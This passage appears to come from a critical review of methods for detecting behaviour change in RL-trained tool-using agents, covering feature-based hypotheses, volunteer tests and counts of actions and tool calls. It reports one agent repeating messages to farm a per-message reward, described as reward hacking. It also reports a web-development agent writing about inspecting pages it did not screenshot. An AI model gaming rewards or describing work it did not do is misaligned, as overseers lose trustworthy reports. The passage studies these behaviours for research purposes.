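The test was also too easy for the features to pass. For the hypothesis that the agent increasingly poses as Napoleon, the excerpt from late in training came from a passage where the feature was active, while the early excerpt was random. A judge who picks the excerpt with imperial titles will usually be right, even if such titles are just as common early in training. The test therefore mainly shows that the description fits the feature. Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both excerpts at random, and the average gain for single features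 was nearly the same, but they give no separate figure for groups of features. Counts of related keywords rose along with the Napoleon features, which is better evidence that the behavior changed.

People found the hypotheses less useful than the judges did. In a test with 32 volunteers, accuracy improved for 7 of 12 groups of features and 1 of 6 hypotheses from summaries. Each hypothesis received only about eight answers, so the individual results are very uncertain.

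The most interesting finding is that the agent started sending the same message repeatedly, which one feature revealed. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message during certain phases of the game. While looking into this, the researchers noticed that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Text searches confirmed that both habits became more common late in training. The behavior was unexpected, and anyone can verify it in the log, though a person spotted the duplicate diary entries.

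Yan and colleagues interpret the diary entries as reward hacking that spread to a similar action. The model may instead have been becoming repetitive in general, since their method also proposed corrupted text as a behavior. Training without the reward for messages would help distinguish these explanations.

In another comparison, a feature for the tool call that ends a phase separated the successful run from the unsuccessful one at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. A program that counted calls to this tool would presumably have detected the difference just as early.

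They also added ten of the proposed behaviors to the prompt of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The reported p-value of 0.006 seems to be based on 20 games per condition, but they describe only ten games. With ten, the increase would be of borderline statistical significance.

### Counting actions and words

Other studies of tool-use training mostly count actions and describe striking behaviors as individual cases. *VerlTool* (2025) found that a model made fewer tool calls as it learned to answer database questions, but many more as it learned to do web research. It attributes the decline to the model learning to predict what the database would return instead of checking.

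*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) combines such counts with a comparison by GPT-5, which tagged the differences in 30 pairs of traces. Each pair came from the same task, with one trace from before reinforcement learning and one from after. After training on one set of tasks, the most frequent tag was "more-tool-calls", and tool calls rose from 31.3 to 40.9 per trace. Self-correction phrases rose from 0.63 to 1.14. After training on another set, tool calls fell by 8% and self-correction phrases fell from 19.7 to 8.0.

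The two runs started from the same checkpoint, so its rate of self-correction should have been the same in both comparisons, but it was 0.63 in one and 19.7 in the other. This is probably because the first comparison used software repair and the second apparently used finance questions. The evaluation tasks may therefore explain part of the contrast between the runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* also reports on three nearly identical training runs, whose average benchmark scores differed by at most about two points, but it doesn't compare their behavior.

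The same behavior can also increase both when an agent improves and when it gets worse within one run. In the first run, self-correction had increased by the checkpoint that solved more tasks. It increased sharply again as the reward collapsed from about 0.51 to 0.13, while the agent made fewer tool calls and often ran out of time. A chart of self-correction alone would show a continuing rise, without distinguishing the improvement from the collapse.

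*WebCoder* (2026) examined 1,556 traces from the first 14 steps of training a web-development agent and found a similar gap between what the agent wrote and what it did. The agent wrote more and more about inspecting its pages, without a corresponding increase in how often it took screenshots of them.
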